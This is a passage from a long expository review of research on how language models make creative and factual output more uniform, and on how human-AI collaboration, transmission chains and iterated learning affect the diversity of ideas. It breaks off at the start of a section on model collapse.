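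The agreement has several plausible causes. Companies train on much of the same web text, such as Common Crawl, and use similar tuning methods. Some models are also trained on text generated by other companies' models. *Artificial Hivemind* suggests shared data and synthetic data as possible causes but did not test either. Raters' preference for familiar text could add to the effect. If two base models assign similar probabilities to the possible answers, and tuning pushes each model towards its most probable answer, they will often give the same one. These causes are hard to separate while companies keep their training details secret.

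### Whether newer models do better

*Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models answered the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind* and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. The researchers measured the distance (one minus the similarity) between answers from different companies' models of about the same age. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for the unusual uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 for the 100 questions.

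Models from different companies have grown more alike, but the change was large on only one of the two tasks. The researchers took a single answer from each model and did not control for the length of the answers. Two long lists of uses may score higher on similarity than two short ones simply because they have more room to overlap.

Wright and colleagues asked each model about each topic in 200 ways and found an improvement in the variety of factual claims a single model made. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 showed the largest gains, while the Qwen models did not improve. GPT-5 reached an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the top 40 pages of a Google search. Within model families, larger versions made less varied claims than smaller ones.

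These trends are compatible, because a new model can give a wider range of facts than its predecessor and still use the same metaphor most often as its competitors do. Peter and colleagues found that four recent low-cost models, including GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku, gave no more varied answers on climate solutions than small, older tuned models. The recent models mentioned nuclear power much more often, however, so the ideas that tuning suppresses can change from one generation to the next.

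### Getting the variety back

The easiest remedy is to ask for another answer. In *NoveltyBench*, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the variety of the eight researchers when the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one. Rewording the question or adding a general instruction to give unique answers helped only slightly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers at once, together with their probabilities. This should increase variety because the most typical response to a request for a range of jokes is a varied set, rather than the stock joke that a request for one typically gets. In their test on Tulu 3 after preference training, the method kept about two-thirds of the base model's diversity on poems, compared with 24 per cent for a direct request.

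Much of the benefit of verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, may come from asking for several answers. Human raters scored the variety of jokes on a scale from 1 to 4. Direct requests got 1.83, a plain request for five jokes got 2.93, and verbalized sampling got 3.01. Asking for probabilities made more difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about the same as, or worse than, asking for all the possible answers.

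Some prompts also change the wording more than the ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Similarity scores fell, and the share of the most common idea dropped from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

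Companies can also train models to give more varied answers. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several methods. DivPO selects good but rare answers as training examples, and CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Such training would help people who never think to ask for a second answer. A company could get some of the same benefit more cheaply by adding a hidden prompt for variety.

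This suggests that much of the missing variation is still in the models, since a prompt can't bring out a metaphor that a model never learned. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* similarly argues that models contain unconventional knowledge that standard ways of generating text hide. But prompts recover this variation unevenly. When Peter and colleagues told models to brainstorm before answering, renewable energy became less dominant, but alternative economic systems remained rare. A model that specialises in climate questions kept more of the base models' range.

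Other knowledge may be absent from the models, or at least very hard to reach. Wright and colleagues asked models in English about people and events from particular countries and compared the claims with Wikipedia. For five of the eight countries, the answers reflected the English articles more than those in the local language, and for none did they clearly reflect the local-language articles more. Giving models web pages to read made their claims more varied, but less so for countries that the search results covered poorly. A gardener can get a chatbot to suggest other sowing weeks by asking, but no prompt will produce what local growers know if hardly anyone has written it down.

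## What happens when many people use the same model

A model's repetitive answers matter less if people ignore them or rework them heavily. To find out whether they do, researchers have compared people who write or brainstorm with a model's help to people who work alone. They usually find that with a model's help, each person's work improves but different people's work becomes more alike.

### Many users, one distribution

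Suppose a hundred people each invent a toy. If they work alone, they draw on different memories, and their ideas range from poor to excellent. If they all ask the same chatbot, they draw from one distribution, and most get something close to the model's most likely answer. Each person may well end up with a better toy, but the hundred toys are less varied. Drawing from the same distribution would explain why Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), cited by Youngblood and colleagues, found that ideas became more similar across the group but not within each person's list.

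In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for new products that students could buy for under $50. When the model listed many ideas in one session, their diversity (one minus the average similarity) was 0.679. When each idea came from a new session, it was 0.452. Ideas from students scored 0.773. Within a session, the model's earlier suggestions are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Separate users each start a new session, so 0.452 is probably closer to the diversity a population gets if everyone asks once.

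Users also make a model's answers more alike by writing similar prompts. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity?* reports that participants in brainstorming experiments often gave ChatGPT similar prompts. Everyone in an experiment has the same task, so their prompts are probably more alike than those of people working on different problems.

### Stories and toys

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, had 293 people each write an eight-sentence adventure story. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one plot idea or up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to the model. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas were rated 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9.0 per cent higher for usefulness (suitability for readers and publishers)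 than stories by those who worked alone. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained little.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story was to the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one GPT-4 idea raised the score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. These increases are small, but they equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of the 8.1-point range of scores among unaided stories. The design probably made the stories more alike, because every request on a given topic sent GPT-4 the same one-sentence prompt. But writers could not copy and paste the ideas, which may have limited this effect.

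Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. A writer gains by using the model no matter what others do, and suffers almost none of the harm if stories in general become more alike.

The nine toys called "Build-a-Breeze Castle" come from a series of experiments by Lee and Chung. In those experiments, raters judged ideas 0.32 to 1.88 standard deviations more creative when people had used ChatGPT, according to Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"*. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed the data in *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, comparing the ideas with one another. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that diversity was significantly lower with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments.

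The toy task is therefore a clear example of a general pattern. One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in diversity, possibly because its task left little room for variety. Terwiesch and colleagues also acknowledge that Lee and Chung designed their tasks to measure individual creativity, not the diversity of a group's ideas.

Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined the results of 28 studies. AI assistance raised creativity by 0.27 standard deviations and lowered diversity by 0.86. The diversity estimate is based on six experiments from four studies, with 1,017 participants, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33. Without one outlying result, the estimate drops to 0.66. Judging by its title, one of the four studies compared people's stories with stories that models wrote by themselves. The direction of the effect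 on diversity is fairly well established for tasks like these, but its size remains uncertain.

### Whether the lost ideas were any good

Inventors usually develop only their best ideas. As in Henrich's model of skill, the quality of the best idea depends on how many ideas there are, how good they are on average and how much their quality varies. An AI model can reduce this variation and still improve the best idea if it raises the average quality enough.

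Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 product ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4. The model's ideas were much more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41 to 0.43, depending on the prompt, compared with 0.22 for the students. Most of the gap remained after a model had rewritten all 400 ideas, so the difference was mainly in content rather than wording. Yet when potential customers said what they would buy, the model's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth.

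The further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people generally wanted to buy the product. The students and the model produced equal numbers of ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and purchase intent.

The narrowing may therefore do little harm to someone who wants a product to sell next year. But purchase intent measures only immediate appeal. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, players needed ingredients from a path that looked second best at the time, and surveyed customers would probably have rejected that path.

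### When only some people use the model

These experiments compare groups with and without a model, whereas in most real populations some people use one and others don't. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, derive the diversity of such a mixture. Let x be the share of people who use the model, and pick two pieces of work at random. The chance that both are unaided is (1 − x)², the chance that both are assisted is x², and the chance of one of each is 2x(1 − x). The average difference between two pieces is therefore

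D(x) = (1 − x)²D_H + x²D_A + 2x(1 − x)D_HA

where D_H is the average difference between two unaided pieces, D_A between two assisted pieces, and D_HA between an unaided piece and an assisted one. Suppose D_H is 0.8 and D_A is 0.4. The outcome then depends on how far assisted work is from unaided work:

| Share using the model | Diversity if D_HA = 0.7 | Diversity if D_HA = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
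| 25% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 75% | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the last column, the first users add variety because their work is unlike anyone else's. Diversity peaks when about one person in six uses the model, then falls as assisted pieces increasingly resemble one another. Diversity rises and then falls like this whenever D_HA is larger than D_H and universal use lowers diversity.

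To measure these quantities, Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 short stories or scientific hypotheses for each of eight tasks and eleven ways of working. One task was to explain why the stars are disappearing one by one. In the paper's examples, people blamed a cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion, while all three of the model's explanations involved dark matter. With a single model, quality generally rose and diversity generally fell as the share of people using it grew. Diversity fell fastest when people copied the model's output.

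People who edit the model's output take only part of their work from it. Nguyen and colleagues represent the model's influence with a number λ from 0 to 1. If assisted work is a mixture of the model's kind of output (a share λ) and people's own, the formula still holds with λx in place of x, provided D_A and D_HA are measured on the model's unedited output. If everyone uses the model but λ is one half, diversity is the same as if half the population copied its output outright.

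A fitted version of this formula predicted diversity in settings left out of the fit with an average error of 0.016, compared with 0.031 for a curve based only on the share of users. However, Nguyen and colleagues simulated adoption by mixing finished pieces, so their calculation leaves out any effect that users of the model have on non-users.

### Who does which part of the work

AI assistance narrows the range of results more when the model produces most of the work. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), people wrote stories without AI on one day and with it on the next, and GPT-4o sorted the stories by genre. When people left the ideas and outline to the model, genre similarity rose from 0.53 to about 0.59. It did not rise significantly when they stayed involved in those stages.

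Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity also depended on who wrote the final text. When the model supplied ideas and people wrote, hypotheses were more diverse than unaided ones, and stories were only slightly less diverse than unaided ones. When people supplied the ideas and the model wrote, diversity was lower on both tasks. Some of this difference may be in wording, because a model that writes everyone's final text will give it a common style.

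A larger experiment, with 844 participants, also found that AI ideas can broaden what people write. Participants saw example ideas and then thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. Those who saw many AI examples produced a more varied set of ideas. The examples served as advice, since participants still had to come up with their own answers. Holzner and colleagues include this experiment when they compare people's creativity with AI's, but they leave its prominent contrary result out of their estimate for diversity.

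### Several models and personas

People could also avoid convergence by using different models. Terwiesch and colleagues pooled ideas from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude. The pool's diversity score was 0.763, not significantly below the students' 0.773. The most diverse single model scored 0.756, so pooling mainly helps people who would otherwise have used a less diverse model. No person adapted the models' ideas in this comparison.

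Another method is to give the model a persona, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. Random personas raised GPT-4o's diversity from 0.679 to 0.757 in the same research, but their effect is unreliable. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed business ideas that Boussioux and others had generated with GPT-4, and found them more alike with random personas than without in all four comparisons. More eccentric personas, including Martians, moved the ideas further from the students' but left them clustered together.

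Asking GPT-4o for bolder ideas backfired. After it had made each idea in a set bolder twice, diversity was only 0.575, and many of the products were now scented. Diversity was higher, at 0.739, when students chose the problem and the model proposed a different solution.

There is less evidence on what people do with this extra variety. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 plots from ten personas, and attributed the original loss of diversity to the uniform way people had received ideas. The study had limited statistical power, so it could have missed a modest loss of diversity. Nguyen and colleagues provide stronger evidence. When they replaced their single model with a mixture of five models and many personas, the work people produced with it was more diverse in most settings.

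### What people converge on

As people converge, some kinds of content become more common and others rarer. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, stories drew less on personal experience and more on popular genres as people handed more of the creative work to the model. Personal experience is one of the few sources that people don't share with one another or with the model, so this loss may matter more than the change in the similarity score suggests.

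Sourati and colleagues argue that the convergence is towards the norms of English-speaking, affluent people in the Global North. They cite research by Alvero and others in which college application essays written by a model resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within groups. This shows a bias in what models write. Applicants who use them plausibly pick it up, but the research doesn't show how much. A direct test would give writers from several cultures the same task with and without a model, and check whether one group's style moved towards another's.

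A closer parallel comes from speech, where Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that voice assistants lead some users to soften their accents. These users change their own speech to suit the machine, and people with less standard accents have more to change.

### After people stop using the model

If the similarity comes only from sampling the same distribution, it should disappear when people go back to working without the model. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) followed 61 students through a week of creative tasks, such as finding new uses for a pen. About half used ChatGPT on the middle five days. Everyone worked without it on the first and last days, and again about a month later.

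The students who used ChatGPT produced more creative work while they had it, but they lost most of that advantage on the last day. The similarity of their ideas lasted longer. On the first day, the average similarity was 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other group. A month later, when both groups listed uses for a sponge, it was 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other.

One explanation is that the students had learned a way of answering from ChatGPT. If so, taking ChatGPT away would not fully restore the earlier variety. But the later result comes from one task and about 30 people in each group, so a few students who happened to think alike could account for part of the gap. The same four researchers reported lasting similarity again in a 2026 journal article, but this is not independent confirmation.

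*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) provides some separate support. In its randomised experiments, people did better while using a model, but on a later unaided test they did worse than people who had never used one. People's ideas could also remain more alike after they had used a model that suggested strategies for thinking. Advice on how to think might have a more lasting effect than a ready-made idea, because a strategy is easier to reuse than a particular answer.

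### A single round

Nearly all of these experiments collect separate pieces of work and compare them once. Doshi and Hauser's writers never read one another's stories, so plots could not spread or die out depending on how good they were. Liu and colleagues followed people over time, but the participants did not build on one another's ideas. As Youngblood and colleagues point out, pooling the work of isolated participants does not show how a population changes.

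Measuring diversity after a single round can give the wrong ranking. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), AI-only networks led on diversity at first, and mixed networks of people and AI overtook them only in later rounds.

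## What repeated passing through models and people does

Most ideas get passed on many times. A gardener repeats a tip in different words, and someone else puts that version into a chatbot and posts the answer. Researchers study this process with transmission chain experiments, in which each participant receives the previous participant's version and passes on their own. In a long chain, a bias too small to notice in one round can determine the final version.

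### Where a chain of learners settles

Griffiths and Kalish analyzed a simple case of iterated learning, in which each learner learns from data produced by the previous one and then produces data for the next, in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007). Each of their learners starts with a prior, the probability it gives to each hypothesis before seeing any data. It updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities (the posterior), and produces data from it. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if all the learners share a prior, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain gets longer, whatever the chain started with.

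Suppose that each gardener believes either that late sowing is better or that early sowing is better. Before hearing any advice, they all give late sowing a 0.7 probability of being better and early sowing 0.3. Gardeners recommend the sowing time they believe is better 90 per cent of the time, and the other time 10 per cent of the time. Each new gardener hears one recommendation and has no other evidence.

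After hearing "late", a new gardener gives A a probability of

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.63/0.66 = 0.955

After hearing "early", the same calculation gives 0.07/0.34, or 0.206. The pupil of someone who believes A therefore ends up believing A with probability 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.206 = 0.88. For the pupil of someone who believes B, the probability is 0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9 × 0.206 = 0.28. If a share x of one generation believes A, the share in the next is

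0.88x + 0.28(1 − x) = 0.28 + 0.6x

The share of people who believe A stays the same from one generation to the next only when it equals the prior, 70 per cent. In a village where nobody believes A at first, the share rises to 28 per cent after one generation, 45 per cent after two and 65 per cent after five.

Once the share of people who hold each belief matches the prior, it stays there. If 70 of 100 gardeners believe A and 30 believe B, the 70 give 63 recommendations of late sowing and 7 of early sowing, while the 30 give 3 and 27. Of the 66 pupils who hear "late", 63 choose A, and of the 34 who hear "early", 7 choose A. In total, 70 pupils choose A, the same number as among the gardeners who taught them.

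Clearer communication slows the process without changing where it ends. If recommendations matched beliefs 99 per cent of the time, the village would take about 14 generations to move halfway to the prior, instead of one or two.

Settling at the prior removes any trace of a village's starting beliefs, and it can raise diversity as well as lower it. The effective number of beliefs rises from 1 to 1.84 in a village where everyone starts out believing B, and falls from 2 to 1.84 in a village that starts evenly split.

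The result depends on learners picking at random from the posterior. If they always choose the more probable hypothesis, and recommendations are 90 per cent reliable, they believe whatever they hear, so the prior has no influence and the village ends up evenly split. If recommendations are only 60 per cent reliable, A remains more probable even after a gardener hears "early", so everyone believes A from the next generation on. Such learners may therefore ignore their prior or exaggerate it. A language model at a low temperature mostly gives its most likely answer, so it is probably closer to them than to the learners in the theorem.

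Nobody in this chain looks at a harvest, so 70 per cent of the village ends up believing in late sowing even if early sowing is much better. A gardener who compares harvests brings in information from outside the chain, so the theorem no longer applies.

### One model at many links

Now suppose that the gardeners lean the other way, with a prior of 0.3 for A, and that a chatbot with a prior of 0.7 replaces a gardener at a share m of the links, chosen at random. The same calculation gives a resting point of 0.3 + 0.4m. With no chatbot, 30 per cent of the village believes A. This rises to 50 per cent with the chatbot at half the links and 66 per cent with it at nine links out of ten. If one model is used at nearly every link, the whole culture settles close to that model's prior.

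The formula is simple because the numbers in this example are symmetrical, but the resting point would lie between the two priors with other numbers too. People could have a similar influence if they all leaned the same way, but usually some lean early and some late, so their biases partly cancel out. A single model has the same bias at every link and in every village, so villages with different customs drift towards the same one.

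This argument treats a language model as a Bayesian learner with a fixed prior, which is a big simplification. Retraining is arguably also a form of iterated learning, but a chain can drift even if the model never changes, and experimenters can observe that drift directly.

### Chains of models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran transmission chains with language models in 2023. Youngblood and colleagues report that the models favoured material that was negative, threatening, socially important or consistent with gender stereotypes. Perez and colleagues later likened such chains to the telephone game, in which children whisper a message along a line. They looked for "cultural attractors", the kinds of text that retellings drift towards whatever the starting text.

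In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) followed texts through 100 steps. At each step, Gemini 3.0 Flash received only the previous version and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. They ran 100 separate chains for each text.

One of their tests closely resembles convergence to a prior. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, all with the same content, in tones that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a 10-point scale of assertiveness, the texts started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 steps, their averages had converged to around 4.4, all within 0.6 points of one another. The texts that had started out tentative still averaged slightly lower (4.29) than those that had started out assertive (4.54). If every claim is written with the same moderate confidence, readers can't tell a guess from a well-established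 fact.

Emotional tone didn't converge as clearly. On a 7-point scale of intensity, the most excited of five posts about a new job fell from 6.75 to 3.65, while the second most excited fell from 5.05 to 1.50. A moderately excited post fell only from 4.02 to 3.17. If the model moved all text toward a single level of intensity, these posts should have ended up closer together. It may move text toward different levels, depending on what else the text contains.

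The chains also lost content. A 195-word news article about a library renovation contained 26 details that Ghafouri and Ferrara had marked in advance. On average, 8.8 of them survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The city's name survived in every chain, but quotations, percentages and hedged statements often disappeared within three steps. Another text set out three views on data privacy, and on average fewer than one survived.

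Much of this loss follows from the instruction to share the important parts, and a human editor might cut as much. But the models cut some arguments more than others. When four arguments about a policy appeared in the same text, those that people find persuasive kept 25 per cent of their key ideas, while weaker ones kept 14 per cent. Arguments for and against the policies survived about equally well. This selection is often sensible, but it works against considerations that few people yet find convincing. Human readers rated the transmitted texts as more polished and credible, although they remembered fewer facts from them.

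In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase a single sentence over and over, a task with less need to leave anything out. When the model always took the most probable next word, it soon began repeating the same sentences. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With random sampling, GPT-4o-mini produced an average of 24 to 31 different sentences in 50 steps, depending on the source of the first sentence. After 500 steps the averages were 104 to 163, and at least two-thirds of the chains were still producing new sentences.

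The mathematics allows diversity to go either way in such a chain. What can't increase is the difference between two starting points:

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

X and Y are two distributions of texts, and XP and YP are those distributions after one step through the same model with the same prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable two distributions are. The bean villages converge in the same way. A village where everyone believes A and a village where everyone believes B start 100 percentage points apart, but are 60 points apart after one generation and 36 after two. Each village still becomes more diverse than it was at the start.

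Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if a single word had changed. Their results show that models can keep producing new wordings, but don't establish that the ideas are new.

### More words without more ideas

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) measured wording and meaning separately in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They had three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds with no set topic, and ran three such conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They counted the different words in each conversation and used embeddings to track how far its meaning had moved from where it began.

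The vocabulary grew throughout, but the conversations did not move far from where they started. The average embedding distance between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was 0.19, where 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. In a comparison matched for topic and length, discussions among people on Reddit moved 0.14 further from their starting point.

"Collapse" is a strong word for this, because the distance from the start rose quickly and then levelled off. The conversations stalled rather than converging on a single point. A separate score for the range of meanings within a stretch of text, which can't exceed 1, fell by only 0.02 between the early and late rounds, while the gap between the models and the Reddit users on that score was 0.31. The two figures come from slightly different calculations, but they suggest that the models' conversations were narrow from the beginning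 and became only a little narrower.

Kong and colleagues tried thirteen ways of restoring diversity, and none worked reliably. Raising the temperature very high failed most clearly. Going from 0 to 2 made Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, use about 36 times as many different words, but the average distance from its starting point fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Neither mixing models from different companies nor injecting random material every 30 rounds reliably helped. Training a model to be more diverse made separate conversations differ, but only because the model repeated different nonsense in each one. Most of these tests used three conversations per model and condition, so they could have missed modest improvements.

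A single model continuing its own text levelled off in much the same way, which suggests that agreement between the speakers isn't the main cause. Models also drifted in different directions. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6-Luna moved towards collectivist themes, while two others moved towards individualist ones. This fits the idea that each model has its own resting point. So a society using several models might keep some variety that it would lose with only one, even if mixing them in one conversation adds little.

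These models had no task, no new information from outside and nothing to test their ideas against. Few real conversations are so isolated, and people are the most obvious source of new material.

### Stories on a grid

*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment in which mixed networks overtook AI-only ones. Participants occupied the 25 positions of a 5×5 grid. In each of 25 rounds, they chose a story from a neighbouring position and elaborated on it, and their version became available in the next round. The experiment involved 879 people, who each took part once. GPT-4o filled every position in the AI-only condition and about half in the mixed one. All the networks began with the same short story about a man called John who can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it.

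| Network | Average diversity | Change, first to last five rounds | Average creativity rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.880 | −0.034 | 3.57 |
| Mixed | 0.860 | +0.098 | 2.33 |
| People only | 0.823 | not given | 2.48 |

The mixed network's stories were more diverse by the end, but the AI-only network's stories were slightly more diverse over the whole experiment and received much higher creativity ratings.

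Shiiku and colleagues attribute the difference to what each kind of writer kept. GPT-4o quickly dropped John and his key, and its stories moved towards cosmic themes, with words such as "celestial" persisting from round to round. People kept John, the cat and the keys to the end. In the mixed network, GPT-4o introduced new elements and people maintained continuity, which produced stories somewhere between GPT-4o's and people's.

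This explanation is plausible, but the measure of diversity makes it hard to test. The researchers compared stories by the words they shared, giving more weight to words that few stories used. A comedy and a ghost story about John's keys therefore count as similar, while two stories about the wonder of the universe count as different if they use different words. Because every network started from the same story, writers could also score higher just by forgetting it. The measure therefore penalises retaining what came before, which people must do for knowledge to accumulate.

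The number of independent tests is also much smaller than 879. A network with 25 positions and 25 rounds produces 625 stories, which is exactly the number of people in the human-only condition and the number of GPT-4o calls in the AI-only condition. That implies one network of each kind. If a theme happened to catch on early in a network, it could have shaped everything that followed. In the mixed condition, people wrote only 254 stories, or about 41 per cent of the total if that network was the same size.

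Shiiku, Marjieh and others repeated the approach with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI agents in *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity* (2026). AI-only networks again lost diversity over time, and mixed networks were the most diverse. People's own stories were also more diverse in mixed networks than in networks of people alone. Combining GPT with Claude produced part of the gain in diversity that came from mixing people and AI. The study makes the pattern more credible, although its team overlapped with the earlier one and its task was similar.

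A grid may also protect diversity. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that sparse networks such as grids preserve more solutions, because ideas need many steps to cross them. Partial copying has a similar effect, and participants in the story experiment had to add to what they copied. If everyone takes advice directly from the same chatbot, neither protection applies, so the population could converge faster than the networks in this experiment.

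### Which step the person takes

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested where a single human step adds the most variety to a story. The experiment divided the writing into six stages: a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or a fresh call to GPT-4 Turbo handled each stage. The researchers used embeddings to compare stories written from the same prompt, so their measure reflects meaning more than shared words.

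Chains made up only of people had an average diversity of 0.53, against 0.19 for chains of AI alone. Two separate AI chains even produced the same plot, in which a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter. Raters nevertheless preferred the AI stories, by 5.10 to 4.35 on a 7-point scale. The other four conditions gave people one role and left the rest to AI:

| Person's role | Diversity of final stories | Change since the first draft |
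|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 | about +0.02 |
| Revising | 0.40 | +0.23 |

When people wrote the plans, the stories were still more varied after five AI stages. The variety in human-written drafts faded faster, probably because AI had written the plan and then reworded the draft twice. Human reviews made almost no difference because the AI revisers used little of the advice. Youngblood and colleagues describe a similar result in programming, where replacing a human judge with an AI one caused no loss as long as a person still wrote the instructions.

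Revising produced the most diverse stories, but its lead over planning was not statistically clear. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the revising chains had two rounds of revision and so included two human contributions, while the planning chains included one. Revised stories had the lowest average creativity rating of the four, at 4.54, but the differences were not statistically significant.

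People and AI also changed stories in different ways. About 22 per cent of people's changes removed a story element or altered its role in the plot. GPT-4 Turbo mostly reworded existing text (44 per cent of its changes) or added detail. Rewording can move a story's embedding without changing the plot, so the small rise in diversity that Li, Hu and colleagues found in all-AI chains, of 0.024 over two revisions, probably doesn't reflect new ideas. Diversity in all-human chains fell by 0.11 over the same period, but part of that fall may have come from improvements to the stories. In one chain, the prompt was about an AI's first conscious experience, but the draft had drifted to a young man asleep on a bench. The next person turned that scene into the AI's first conscious experience, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

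AI-only stories were the least diverse in these chains, although on average they were the most diverse on the grid. Different measures and starting points probably explain much of this reversal, since people on the grid lost points for keeping John and his keys. Both experiments show that people can make an AI-only process more varied, but their results differ on whether AI adds variety to a human one. Mixed networks on the grid were more diverse than people alone, while no chain with a single human role came close to the diversity of the all-human chains.

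The human stories were also unusually free of AI influence. The researchers removed 40 of 467 stories, including some from people who admitted using AI. They also removed copies of a story about a dragon and a world without pain, which several participants had submitted in separate chains, apparently from an outside source. Removing these made sense for the experiment, but people outside a laboratory regularly use such sources. The AI's stories may also have been unusually uniform, because GPT-4 Turbo is an old model and ran at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed random seed. A rerun at a temperature of 1 with new seeds produced more diverse stories, but they were still less diverse than those from the all-human chains.

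### Searching for a hidden word

Stories have no correct answer, so these experiments can't test whether variety helps a group find one. Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested this with a guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*. Each player made ten guesses at a hidden word, such as "compass" or "river", and got a score after each guess for how close it was in meaning. The best guess so far then went to the next player, for ten rounds. Some games had only human players, some only Gemini 2.5 Flash, and some a random mixture of the two.

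Mixed groups did best, with an average top score of 87.8 per round, while Gemini alone scored lowest of the four main conditions, at 65.3. Groups of people were slower than mixed groups but caught up by the last two rounds. GPT-5.1 alone scored 64.1, and alternating it with Gemini raised the score to 72.8, which closed about a third of the gap between Gemini alone and mixed groups.

The models' weakness was that they stayed close to whatever hint they received. Youngblood and colleagues cite this experiment as finding that models alone settled on a single strategy in 99 per cent of rounds. The figure comes from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which sorted each round of ten guesses by strategy and labelled 99 per cent of the AI-only rounds "exploit", meaning that the guesses stayed in or near the hint's category. When the word was "compass", for example, the AI-only guesses clustered around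 topics such as musical instruments. People were more likely to try something else when the hint had a low score, whereas the models stayed near poor hints as readily as near good ones.

More variety did not always mean better results. In AI-only games, 37 per cent of the guesses were different words, compared with 58 per cent in mixed games. The figure was 86 per cent for people who played all ten rounds alone, but they scored lower than people who passed hints to one another. Raising the models' temperature slightly increased the number of different words they guessed but did not improve their scores. The most successful groups varied their guesses enough to leave a bad region and copied enough to make use of a good one, much as the partly connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's remedy game.

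The models benefited more than people did from mixed groups. Gemini scored much higher when some of its hints came from people, while people scored about the same in mixed groups as in human-only groups. The mixed groups' advantage could shrink with a model that abandons poor hints. Both models date from 2025, and Li, Marjieh and colleagues did not report testing an instruction to do this. Narrow search isn't a fixed property of machines, since machines trained by trial and error have already found strategies that people almost never discover.

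### From people to a model and back

A 2025 experiment by Glickman and Sharot, which Youngblood and colleagues describe, measured how a machine changed people's own judgement, whereas the story and search experiments measured what groups produced. The first group of people had a slight bias, giving one answer 53 per cent of the time. A neural network that learned from their judgements gave that answer 65 per cent of the time. A chain of people only did not amplify the bias in this way.

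A learner that picks the more probable answer, instead of sampling, can exaggerate a small bias like this, as the gardeners did when recommendations were only 60 per cent reliable. People may also defer more to a machine, since merely believing a partner was an AI made participants conform more. A new group of people started with no bias, giving the favoured answer 50 per cent of the time. After six blocks of trials with the network, they gave it 61 per cent of the time, which made them more biased than the people the network had learned from.

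## Training models on text that models wrote

The network in Glickman and Sharot's experiment exaggerated a bias that people already had. A lineage of models can also lose knowledge without any bias, because each model learns from a sample of text, which can leave things out by chance. This is one cause of model collapse. Researchers disagree about how much collapse threatens real models, mostly because they make different assumptions about what each new model is trained on.

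### How sampling loses rare content

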